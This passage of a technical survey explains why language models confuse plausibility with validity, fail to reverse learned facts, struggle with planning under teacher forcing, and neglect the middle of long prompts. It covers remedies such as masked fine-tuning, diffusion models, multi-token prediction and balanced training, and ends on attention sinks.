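| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training on reasoning doesn't either, because Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, has one of the largest gaps.

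According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues described this human-like pattern in 2022. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work in which models choosing between a plausible and an implausible conclusion favored the plausible one, whether or not it followed from the premises.

All these tests use finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the training text from that of the training objective. The text is a likely source of the bias, because most valid arguments that people write down have conclusions they believe, which makes believability a useful clue to validity. People have the same bias without being trained to minimize cross-entropy, so the bias does not require that objective.

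### What the associations contribute

The same associations help models interpret questions that omit details. Massachusetts has a Boston and a Cambridge, and so does England. Someone who asks how far Boston is from Cambridge could logically mean either pair. Most texts that mention the two together are about the American cities, so a model that follows the association will usually interpret the question as the user intended.

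Associations also support right answers to unambiguous questions. Tong and colleagues blanked out single keywords in descriptions of scientists and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average change (in log probability, adjusted for name length) was 0.50 when the original answer was right and 0.45 when it was wrong. Suppressing every strong association would therefore probably damage right answers too.

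### Retrieval, new training text and edits to the model

Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt without changing the model. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a standard keyword search. This improved accuracy on both common and rare facts, especially rare ones. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts.

Smith and colleagues also recommend retrieval for very rare topics. Their fitted curve implies that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the topic of preventing rural school dropout, although this extends the curve far beyond the models they fitted it to. However, *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* reports that another form of lookup, adjusting a model's next-token probabilities by consulting a large store of text, does not improve its prediction of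 rare tokens.

Rebalancing the training data has worked less well. Kang and Choi removed the half of their training examples whose subjects and answers appeared together most often, then trained GPT-J on the rest. Compared with a model trained on a random half, it learned more of the rare facts in the full training set but fewer of the common ones. It did no better on facts outside that set.

Rewriting the text worked better. Zhang and colleagues stated the made-up facts indirectly, using a temporary clue. In a passage, they assigned different colors to several cities and then wrote that a country's capital was the green city, so no city appeared with the country more often than the others. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose from 38.8% to 92.5%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed at 100%.

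With real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the same method raised accuracy on combined questions from 61.3% to 74.6% and lowered it on direct questions from 98.5% to 97.8%. The training objective didn't change, so changing the text can be enough to overcome the shortcut. But the researchers tested this only in further training, not in pretraining, and rewriting general text is much harder than filling in templates.

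Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no new text. They had found that the associations were mainly in the middle layers, while the knowledge that models could reason with was in the lowest third. After training on the plain sentences, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their earlier values and trained the model on the same sentences again. Accuracy on combined questions rose to 51.2% for the made-up facts and 66.2% for the real ones, with no loss on direct questions. The gains are much smaller than those from rewriting the text, and the method requires a second round of training.

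Worked examples are easy to add to a prompt, but they can reduce errors without weakening the association that causes them. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters often inferred drug use that clinical notes did not report. Its false positive rate was 66% in notes that recorded alcohol use and 29% in notes that did not. Adding three examples to the prompt lowered these rates to 48% and 12%, so the gap stayed at about 37 percentage points. The gap between notes that recorded smoking and notes that did not narrowed from 31 points to 18.

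For logic problems, a separate program can handle the step where beliefs interfere. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each statement into a logical formula and has Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, decide whether the conclusion follows. This avoids having to edit the model, which is difficult because earlier research found that the content-independent ways of reasoning models learn are entangled with their knowledge of the world. The prover uses only the formulas, not the meanings of the words, so the result depends on a correct translation. It also cannot supply facts that the statements leave out, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

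## What left-to-right prediction misses, and whether other objectives do better

A model's ability to recall a fact also depends on the order in which the training text states it. A model may learn to name a film from its director but not the director from the film, which researchers call the reversal curse. Left-to-right training can also teach a model to copy the later steps of a solution without learning to choose the first one.

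### Why "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

Suppose a training sentence says that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, is the director of an invented film. Let A be the name and B the description. Leaving out the word "is", the sentence adds this to the loss:

−ln P(A) − ln P(B | A)

Training therefore makes the description more probable after the name. This loss does not include the probability of the name after the description, so that probability can take any value without changing the loss.

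The model has enough information to answer the reversed question. One could calculate how probable the description is after each candidate name. If that probability is 0.9 after "Daphne Barrington" and 0.0001 after each of 999 equally common names, Bayes' rule gives Barrington a probability of 90%. But a user who types the description gets the model's prediction of what comes next, which training on the original sentence never corrected. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a model can be optimal at predicting tokens in one order and poor in another.

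### The 2023 experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, further trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty facts gave the name first and thirty gave the description first, and each appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. The researchers also included other facts stated in both orders, so that the model could learn that the order may vary.

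| What came first in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When the name had come first in training, a model prompted with the description gave the right name no higher probability than a random name, so it had not learned even a weak version of the reversed fact. A larger training set did not help, and smaller models failed in the same way.

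Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it could name the child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in what order the names appeared in GPT-4's training text. Most of these parents are also much less famous than their children, and models recall facts about obscure people less well anyway.

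A model can reverse a fact in its prompt even when it can't reverse the same fact learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity facts. With the whole training set in the prompt, it answered reversed multiple-choice questions almost perfectly. After further training on the same text, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had come after a description in training. Retrieval therefore avoids the problem if the search finds the right document.

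### What the objective contributes

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) studies how the reversal curse develops in a simplified one-layer transformer. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but does not change the weight from B to A. Experiments with small transformers gave the same result for different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and positional encodings.

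However, the next-token objective is not inherently tied to one direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which models trained from scratch on fully reversed text learned about as well as models trained on text in its normal order. A model learns to predict text in the order it appears in training, so the reversal curse comes from the objective and the order of the text together. Common facts usually appear in both orders in a large body of text, but a rare fact may appear in only one.

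Models can learn to answer some reversed questions even when the training text gives each fact in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text, without adding reversed facts or changing the objective. The accuracy of a model with one billion parameters on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 50%.

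Their explanation concerns which of many possible solutions training finds. In a one-layer model, a table of weights records how strongly each input name supports each output name. Facts about husbands fill in the entry from Alice to Bob, and the added statements fill in the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm, a mathematical measure of complexity. If three entries of a two-by-two table are 1, this norm is smallest when the fourth, here the entry from Bob to Alice, is also 1. The proof assumes that opposite relations, such as "husband" and "wife", have exactly opposite vectors, which is only roughly true in real models.

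Lampinen and colleagues found that further training also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds. A different proposed explanation is that the failure comes from how transformers combine information about a concept. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) reports that an architecture designed around this idea overcomes the failure.

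### Reordering the training text

The most direct remedy is to train on the text in both directions, but reversing it token by token does not work. When Kitouni and colleagues tried this on a task that matched keys with values, accuracy on backward questions stayed at 0%. The reversal turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", so the model never trains on the name in its normal order after the description.

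Reversing the order of whole names and phrases solved this task, but it caused a new error in a test of one-way relations, such as being someone's child. The model treated the relation as mutual in 44% of cases, and stopped only when a marker separated the reversed text from ordinary text.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training in both directions, with names kept intact, also improves results on standard tests with the same amount of original text. The model then processes twice as many tokens, so some of this gain may come from the extra computation. With equal computation, reverse training still gave far better results on reversed questions.

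Another option is to have a model write the missing statements. When Lampinen and colleagues added rephrasings, reversals and other inferences written by a language model to the training text, accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose almost to the level seen when the facts were in the prompt. This method shifts the computation needed for reasoning from answering each later question to preparing the training text.

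### Predicting masked tokens

A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens in any order. During training, it receives text with a random share of the tokens masked and predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several rounds. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of model designs, describes LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. LLaDA's training loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the text, so, like a left-to-right model, it learns to make the training text probable.

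If the tokens for "Daphne Barrington" are hidden and the description is visible, the loss now includes the probability of the name given the description. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token model of similar size and general ability. They further trained both on 100 invented biographies and on 94 Wikipedia articles about recent events. Backward questions ask for information that comes earlier in the text than the clues. The scores below are the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

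| Model and training text | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original text | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama, paraphrases in the same order | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama, paraphrases in changed order | not tested | not tested | 72.1% | 62.8% |
| Llama, reverse training | 18.0% | 1.1% | 60.9% | 42.5% |
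| LLaDA, original text | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |

Paraphrasing in the same order helped Llama greatly with forward questions about the biographies but not at all with backward ones. Reverse training did much worse here than Golovneva and colleagues' results suggest, although these training sets were very small.

The last row shows that the reversed direction does not require a diffusion model. In masked fine-tuning, Llama is given a copy of the text with some tokens hidden and learns to write out the full text. It still predicts each token only from earlier ones, but when it predicts "Daphne Barrington", those earlier tokens may now include the description, which appears in the masked copy. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens, the advantage disappeared.

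Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that the model has to practise predicting the item it will be asked for. When they masked descriptions but never names during training, accuracy on questions asking for the name fell to 0% in all three datasets where they could run this test. The models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were also no closer than those for some different facts. The models seem to store the two directions separately, so masking may add a second memory rather than create a single, more flexible one.

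Predicting a hidden name before its description is also not quite the same task as answering a question in which the description comes first. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how one can help with the other. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the score of A is a product:

attention to B × support of B for A

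With common positional encodings, only the first factor depends on B's position. Training on one order strengthens the second factor, and the model can reuse it in the other order if it still attends to B.

In tests on artificial sequences, one-layer diffusion models trained on only one order answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions correctly, while next-token models answered none correctly. The size of the benefit depended on how the architecture encoded position. For sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 43.1% with RoPE, the usual encoding in large models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a distance penalty to attention scores. It was 11.5% with learned vectors for absolute positions, which make how strongly B predicts A depend on B's position.

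Large diffusion models can still fail on reversed questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and on one form of question. It then correctly answered 92.0% of questions such as "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7% of "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of "Whose parent is B?" However, it also got only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which gives A and asks for B, as in training. Unfamiliar wording must therefore explain part of the drop. A remedy that hid whole names at once and added some reversed statements raised the two reversed scores by only about three and one percentage points.

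### How revealed answers hide the first step

The other failure arises when a model learns to write multi-step answers. During ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When it later writes an answer itself, it must rely on its own earlier tokens instead.

A common objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Such a model has still learned to predict each token well, and a program that checks its output might correct the errors. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a case where teacher forcing instead prevents the model from learning the right first step.

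Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central node. Here is a small example with two paths:

5 → 2 → 8 → 4

5 → 7 → 1 → 3

The prompt lists the six links in random order, and the task is to give the path from 5 to 3. The right answer is 5, 7, 1, 3. It is easiest to find by working backwards from 3, since only one link leads into each node on the path.

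Teacher forcing makes most of this answer easier to predict. Once the model has seen the 7, it can find the only link that leaves 7 and copy the 1. Once it has seen the 1, it can copy the 3. Only the choice between 2 and 7 requires looking ahead. A model that guesses between 2 and 7 and copies the rest has a loss of 0.69 nats on that choice and almost none on the other steps.

In principle, the model could still learn to work backwards from the remaining loss. But it now has to learn several operations at once, and getting only some of them right doesn't reduce the loss. If there were ten candidates for each of five operations, only one of 100,000 combinations would predict the first step. Without the copying shortcut, the later nodes would have been easier to learn from, since predicting the 1 from the graph alone takes one step back from the goal and predicting the 7 takes two.

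Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two GPT-style transformers and Mamba, a network without attention, on 200,000 graphs of a given shape. All the models fit their training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had picked one at random. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, even if the path did not lead to the goal. Both architectures failed, which suggests that the cause is the training method rather than attention or the causal mask.

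### Reversing the answer and writing out steps

The same models learned the task much better when the answer ran from the goal back to the start. Each token was then easy to find from the one before it, and even models trained from scratch could succeed. The objective was still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so this failure, too, depends on the order of the text.

A reasoning model could get the same benefit by writing the path backwards before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable tasks if the training text includes intermediate steps. In their own task, the training text has no such steps before the first choice. The path-finding failure should therefore disappear once a model has learned to write the right steps first, but extra text alone would not be enough.

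Writing out steps helps less with the reversal curse. The model can easily reverse "Daphne Barrington is the director" once it has written that sentence, but it can't write the sentence without the name, which it cannot recall. It could list possible directors and check each one, which might work for famous people but not for someone it would never list.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried removing the copying shortcut while keeping the answer in its usual order. They replaced the revealed answer with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the last steps before the first, as expected if it was working backwards. But in most cases the task was too hard for the model to fit even its training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star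 Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that the method did not work consistently.

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. At each position, the model predicts the next N tokens instead of one:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to N

In the example, a model with N = 2 has to predict both the 7 and the 1 when it has seen only the 5. It can't copy the 1 from a revealed 7, so training it to predict the 1 encourages it to learn the backward step. According to *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025), the additional predictions come from output parts that developers can switch off after training, after which the model writes one token at a time as usual.

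Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that multi-token prediction consistently did better than next-token prediction on path-finding, on the number puzzle Countdown, and on checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. They also prove that training a simplified two-layer transformer on the star graph leads it to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards. But a better score does not guarantee that a model has learned the rules of a task. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models trained with multi-token prediction may still learn shortcuts.

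Predicting masked tokens can also remove the copying shortcut. On a star-graph task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Kitouni and colleagues report 50% for next-token prediction and 100% for training that hides a random share of the tokens. Adding token-by-token reversed text to next-token training gave 49%. This is consistent with the success of reversed answers, because reversing the whole text also puts the answer before the graph that the model needs to read.

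### Training costs and ordinary tests

Learning to predict text in every direction is harder than learning to predict it in one. In Kitouni and colleagues' tests on invented biographies, the model trained with random masking reached 68% accuracy on backward questions, compared with 0% for next-token prediction. But its backward accuracy was still improving long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%. On real Wikipedia text, small models trained from scratch with random masking had better backward accuracy than next-token models (7.9% vs. 4.3%) but worse forward accuracy (11% vs. 14%).

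Earlier comparisons suggested that diffusion models might need up to 16 times as much computation as next-token models to predict text equally well. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that those comparisons used each piece of text only once. When models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text, next-token models did better at first, but diffusion models overtook them given enough computation, including on ordinary language tests. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to about 100 passes, compared with about four for next-token models. These results make diffusion more attractive when text is limited than when computation is limited.

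Developers also don't have to train a diffusion model from scratch. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) describes converting pretrained next-token models into diffusion models that generate text faster while keeping strong accuracy.

Masked fine-tuning is easier to adopt because it keeps the existing model. In Pan and colleagues' Wikipedia test, it roughly doubled the computation per training step but needed fewer steps, so the total computation was similar. Peak memory rose from 37.9 to 51.1 gigabytes. The method also slightly improved mathematics scores. A three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.6% after ordinary training on example answers. A Qwen model gained only 1.3 percentage points.

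*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among the large models that already use multi-token prediction. Developers have a reason to use it besides planning, since it can speed up generation by letting a model draft several tokens at once and then check them.

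## Why the start and end of a prompt count for more than the middle

The order of information matters in a prompt as well as in training text. Someone who pastes 20 documents into a prompt and asks about one of them may get a right answer if that document comes first or last, but a wrong one if it comes tenth. Researchers call this problem "lost in the middle", after *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Nelson Liu and colleagues.

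Liu and colleagues placed a document that answered a question among others that did not, then varied only its position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and lowest when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. In a second test, the model had to give the value for one key in a long list of key-value pairs. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), none of the models used information equally well at all positions in either test.

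### Longer prompts and newer models

Some models don't show the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with information near the end. Some, such as Llama 3, also favored the beginning, but in long prompts, models often did better with information in the middle than at the start. The advantage of the end therefore seems more robust than that of the beginning.

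Placing a problem in the middle of a prompt still caused large failures in 2026. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) put a school mathematics problem in the middle of a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, mostly filler text. To check whether position was the cause, the researchers added a second copy of the problem, either in the middle or at the end. The table shows the accuracy of three models when all copies were in the middle.

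| Model | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4% | 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 22% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 92% |

When the second copy was at the end, all nine models tested scored within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The models could evidently solve the problems, since moving a copy was enough to restore their scores. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so four points is two problems.

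This test is harsher than Liu and colleagues' because it puts the task itself in the middle, rather than just a fact the task requires. A model may fail because it doesn't recognize which part of the prompt to respond to. Repeating the task at the end is an easy remedy, but it is less reliable in longer prompts. At 64,000 tokens, it brought two of four models within two points of their scores with the task at the end, while the other two stayed 10 and 12 points below.

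### How repeated averaging favors the first tokens

Chowdhury derives a U-shaped pattern from the transformer's design alone. In an untrained network, the queries and keys are random, so the attention scores are all close to zero and softmax gives every available token about the same weight. Because of the causal mask, the first token in a four-token prompt attends only to itself, the second averages two tokens, the third three and the fourth all four.

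After one layer, each of the four tokens has contributed a quarter of the result at the last position, so there is no position bias yet. In the second layer, the last token averages the four results of the first layer. Token 1 makes up all of the first result, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its share of the final average is therefore

¼ · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

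Token 2 is missing from the first average, so its share is ¼ · (½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.27. The shares of tokens 3 and 4 are about 0.15 and 0.06. The first token has the most influence because it contributes to every average, while the last contributes only to its own.

Further layers make this imbalance stronger. For a long prompt, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. After H layers, the influence at x is proportional to

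(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere in the prompt. With two layers, it falls from 2.3 a tenth of the way through to 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at nine tenths.

So far the calculation gives the last token the least influence. Residual connections change this because they carry a token's own vector past each layer. Suppose that half of each layer's output is its unchanged input and the other half is the average. Over two layers, a quarter of the signal at the last position skips both averages, half goes through one of them and a quarter goes through both. For token 4, this gives

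¼ · 1 + ½ · 0.25 + ¼ · 0.06 ≈ 0.39

| Influence on the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers of averaging | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half of each input carried past | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The values in the last row form a lopsided U. The calculation leaves out the MLPs because they cannot move information between positions, although they do create an untrained network's preference for particular tokens. It also leaves out the positional encoding, which hardly affects the pattern before training. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and rotating a random vector gives another random vector.

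### Measurements before and after training

Chowdhury compared this theory with Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. The study measured each position's influence by the gradient, which is how much a small change to the input there affects the output at the last position. The most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential one in the untrained network, and about 1,000 times as much in the pretrained model.

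By this measure, training made the gap larger. It also extended the region of high influence at the end to the last 10% to 15% of the prompt and added sharp peaks elsewhere. Chowdhury suspected that the peaks marked places where the content changed, and tested this by joining 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The pretrained model had peaks at the joins, while the untrained network had none.

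Chowdhury suggests that ordinary training has trouble increasing the influence of middle positions because positions with weak influence also receive a weak learning signal. In an experiment of 100 training steps, the middle's influence fell further behind the last token's. Pretraining takes far more steps, but the comparison with the finished model is consistent with this result.

Chowdhury acknowledges that gradients do not measure accuracy. A model could have a thousandfold gap in gradients and still find every fact in the middle, if the weaker signal was strong enough to determine the answer. Chowdhury also does not rule out that training could overcome the pattern.

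### How much each layer keeps

The half-and-half split in the example produces a U after two layers but not after many. With 24 such layers, the first of the four tokens would have about 99.7% of the influence and the last almost none, because only a tiny part of the signal would bypass the averaging in every layer. If attention supplied 5% of each layer's output instead of half, the four shares after 24 layers would be about 30%, 17%, 13% and 40%, forming a U again.

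Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyzed networks without residual connections. They proved that, under mild conditions, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This remains true if each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, because information from the first token still reaches later ones through the tokens in between. The shift towards the first token is slower in that case.

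A positional encoding that favors nearby tokens counteracts this shift. For ALiBi with a penalty of m per token of distance, Wu and colleagues estimate that the most influential token after t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 114 tokens for 12 layers and 228 for 24. A stronger penalty moves this position towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the beginning.

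Real models have many layers, but the first token does not end up with all the influence on their output. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how much attention contributes in each layer of a trained model, relative to the residual connection. The theory includes the opposing effects of the causal mask and the residual connections, as well as distance-sensitive positional encodings, which shift influence towards late tokens. The paper also proves that, as layers are added without limit, influence collapses onto the first token only if the contributions of attention add up to infinity.

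The researchers tested their calculation on ten models with between three billion and 176 billion parameters. They compared the predicted influence at each position with gradients, and measured the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match them. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, this distance was 62% of the prompt's length when the calculation left out residual connections, 60% when it assumed a half-and-half split, and 9% when it used the measured contributions.

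For the models that use ALiBi, the calculation used only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured contributions, not the content of the prompt. The broad pattern of influence therefore does not depend on what the text is about. But the contributions come from trained models, so the calculation cannot separate the effect of the design from that of training. Chowdhury separates the two for a few small models by using untrained networks. Herasimchyk and colleagues also do not settle how the pattern of influence relates to the loss of accuracy in the middle.

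### Training tasks that reward the ends

People who hear a list of words also remember the first and last words best. Psychologists have explained this as a sensible response to what people need to remember. Another paper titled *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes that the U-shaped pattern in language models similarly comes from the kinds of recall that training requires.

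Researchers trained two GPT-2 models and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order. The other was to recall only the last one to seven nouns. This second task always required the last noun, but required the seventh from the end only when the model had to recall seven.

Models trained only on whole lists recalled nearly all the nouns, though they tended to start with the first. Models trained only on the second task did best on the nouns closest to the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks together, accuracy on the whole list was U-shaped, highest at the start and end. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but now it sometimes began with the first nouns and sometimes with the last. Llama did show a small U in a related task where the models had to continue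 part of a list.

Each model's design was the same in all these runs, so the tasks determined whether a U appeared, but design also mattered. Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions, and T5 was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token after another, was much more likely to start at the beginning. This suggests that the early preference comes from reading in one direction, whether or not the network is a transformer. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the causal mask.

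Wu and colleagues also varied the training data. Their networks were given eight labeled items and had to output the label of the one that matched a query. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored the beginning, and deeper networks favored it more. A U-shaped bias appeared only when the match was more often in the first and last positions during training and the network had a positional encoding. The networks consisted of attention layers and a small classifier, so they may have lacked the advantage residual connections give to the end of a prompt.

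These experiments show that training data can create or strengthen a U-shaped pattern in small networks, but not that ordinary pretraining text does so. Training on such text probably favors attention to recent words, since the next word often depends on them, but neither study measured how often predicting it requires recall from each position.

Diffusion language models can use text on both sides of a masked token. According to *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), one such model, Dream-7B, answered every question correctly wherever the relevant information appeared in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, twice the length it was trained on. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it did better when the information was close to the answer, but had no advantage when it was at the beginning. This fits the view that reading in one direction causes the preference for early text, although perfect scores on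 the shorter prompts could hide small differences.

### Moving the evidence in the training data

A more direct test of the role of data is to train the same models with the relevant passage in different places. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this with dense retrievers, which find documents by comparing a vector for the query with a vector for each document. They generated questions whose answers appeared only in the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article. They then trained four versions of each of eight models, one for each position and one with an equal mix, using about 41,000 examples each.

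In all eight models, the retriever did best when the evidence was in the same position as in training. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-0.6B on one test. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right document is nearer the top of the search results.

| Evidence in training | Test evidence early in the document | Test evidence late in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
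| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Some of the models had a causal mask and some did not, and they used several kinds of positional encoding or none. Therefore, no design feature determined the direction of the bias. Before this training, the models with a causal mask slightly favored late text, while those without one slightly favored early text. Traces of these tendencies remained in some models afterward.

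The equal mix made the retrievers much less sensitive to position. Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity as one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best position's. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 0.068 with the equal mix and 0.409 after training on evidence at the end. Across models and tests, the equal mix reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87% relative to the worst one-sided training. On the test in the table, it also gave five of the eight models their best average score, and the other three came within 0.007 of theirs.

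Retrievers trained on balanced data perform worse when the evidence in real documents is mostly near the beginning. On FEVER, a standard test where this is the case, retrievers trained on early evidence averaged 0.491 and balanced ones 0.357. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced retrievers did better, with 0.393 against 0.351. A bias towards the beginning is useful if the evidence is usually there, and it will raise scores on a benchmark with mostly early evidence.

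Yu and colleagues studied models with at most 1.1 billion parameters and changed only a later stage of training. Because a retriever produces a vector rather than an answer, the same change might affect a chatbot differently. But training on more varied positions has also helped models that generate text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) further trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens, placed within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model largely overcame the loss in the middle. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, also flattens the curve.

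Mistral-7B kept its causal mask and residual connections, so these features do not make poor accuracy in the middle of a prompt inevitable. Overall, the evidence suggests that the architecture initially biases a model toward the start and end of the prompt, and that training determines how much this bias affects its answers. Measuring gradients and accuracy in the same model, before and after balanced training, would test this more directly.

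### Why attention collects on the first token

Trained models often give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention, and 83% in one layer.

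A sink differs from the early advantage in Chowdhury's calculation. That advantage arises in an untrained network, where every layer spreads its attention almost evenly and the first token gains influence only because the layers build on one another. A sink develops during training and concentrates attention within a single layer. It may have little influence on the answer, because attention multiplies each token's value by its weight, and a token with a value near zero adds almost nothing even if its weight is 0.9.

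Sinks can be useful because softmax weights must add up to one. Each attention layer contains several heads, which are separate attention calculations run in parallel, and some heads respond only to a particular pattern. One head in Google's Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head's attention still has to go somewhere, and it goes to the start marker.

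Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that an attention sink is unavoidable for one kind of task. Each sequence begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the vectors so far, excluding the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

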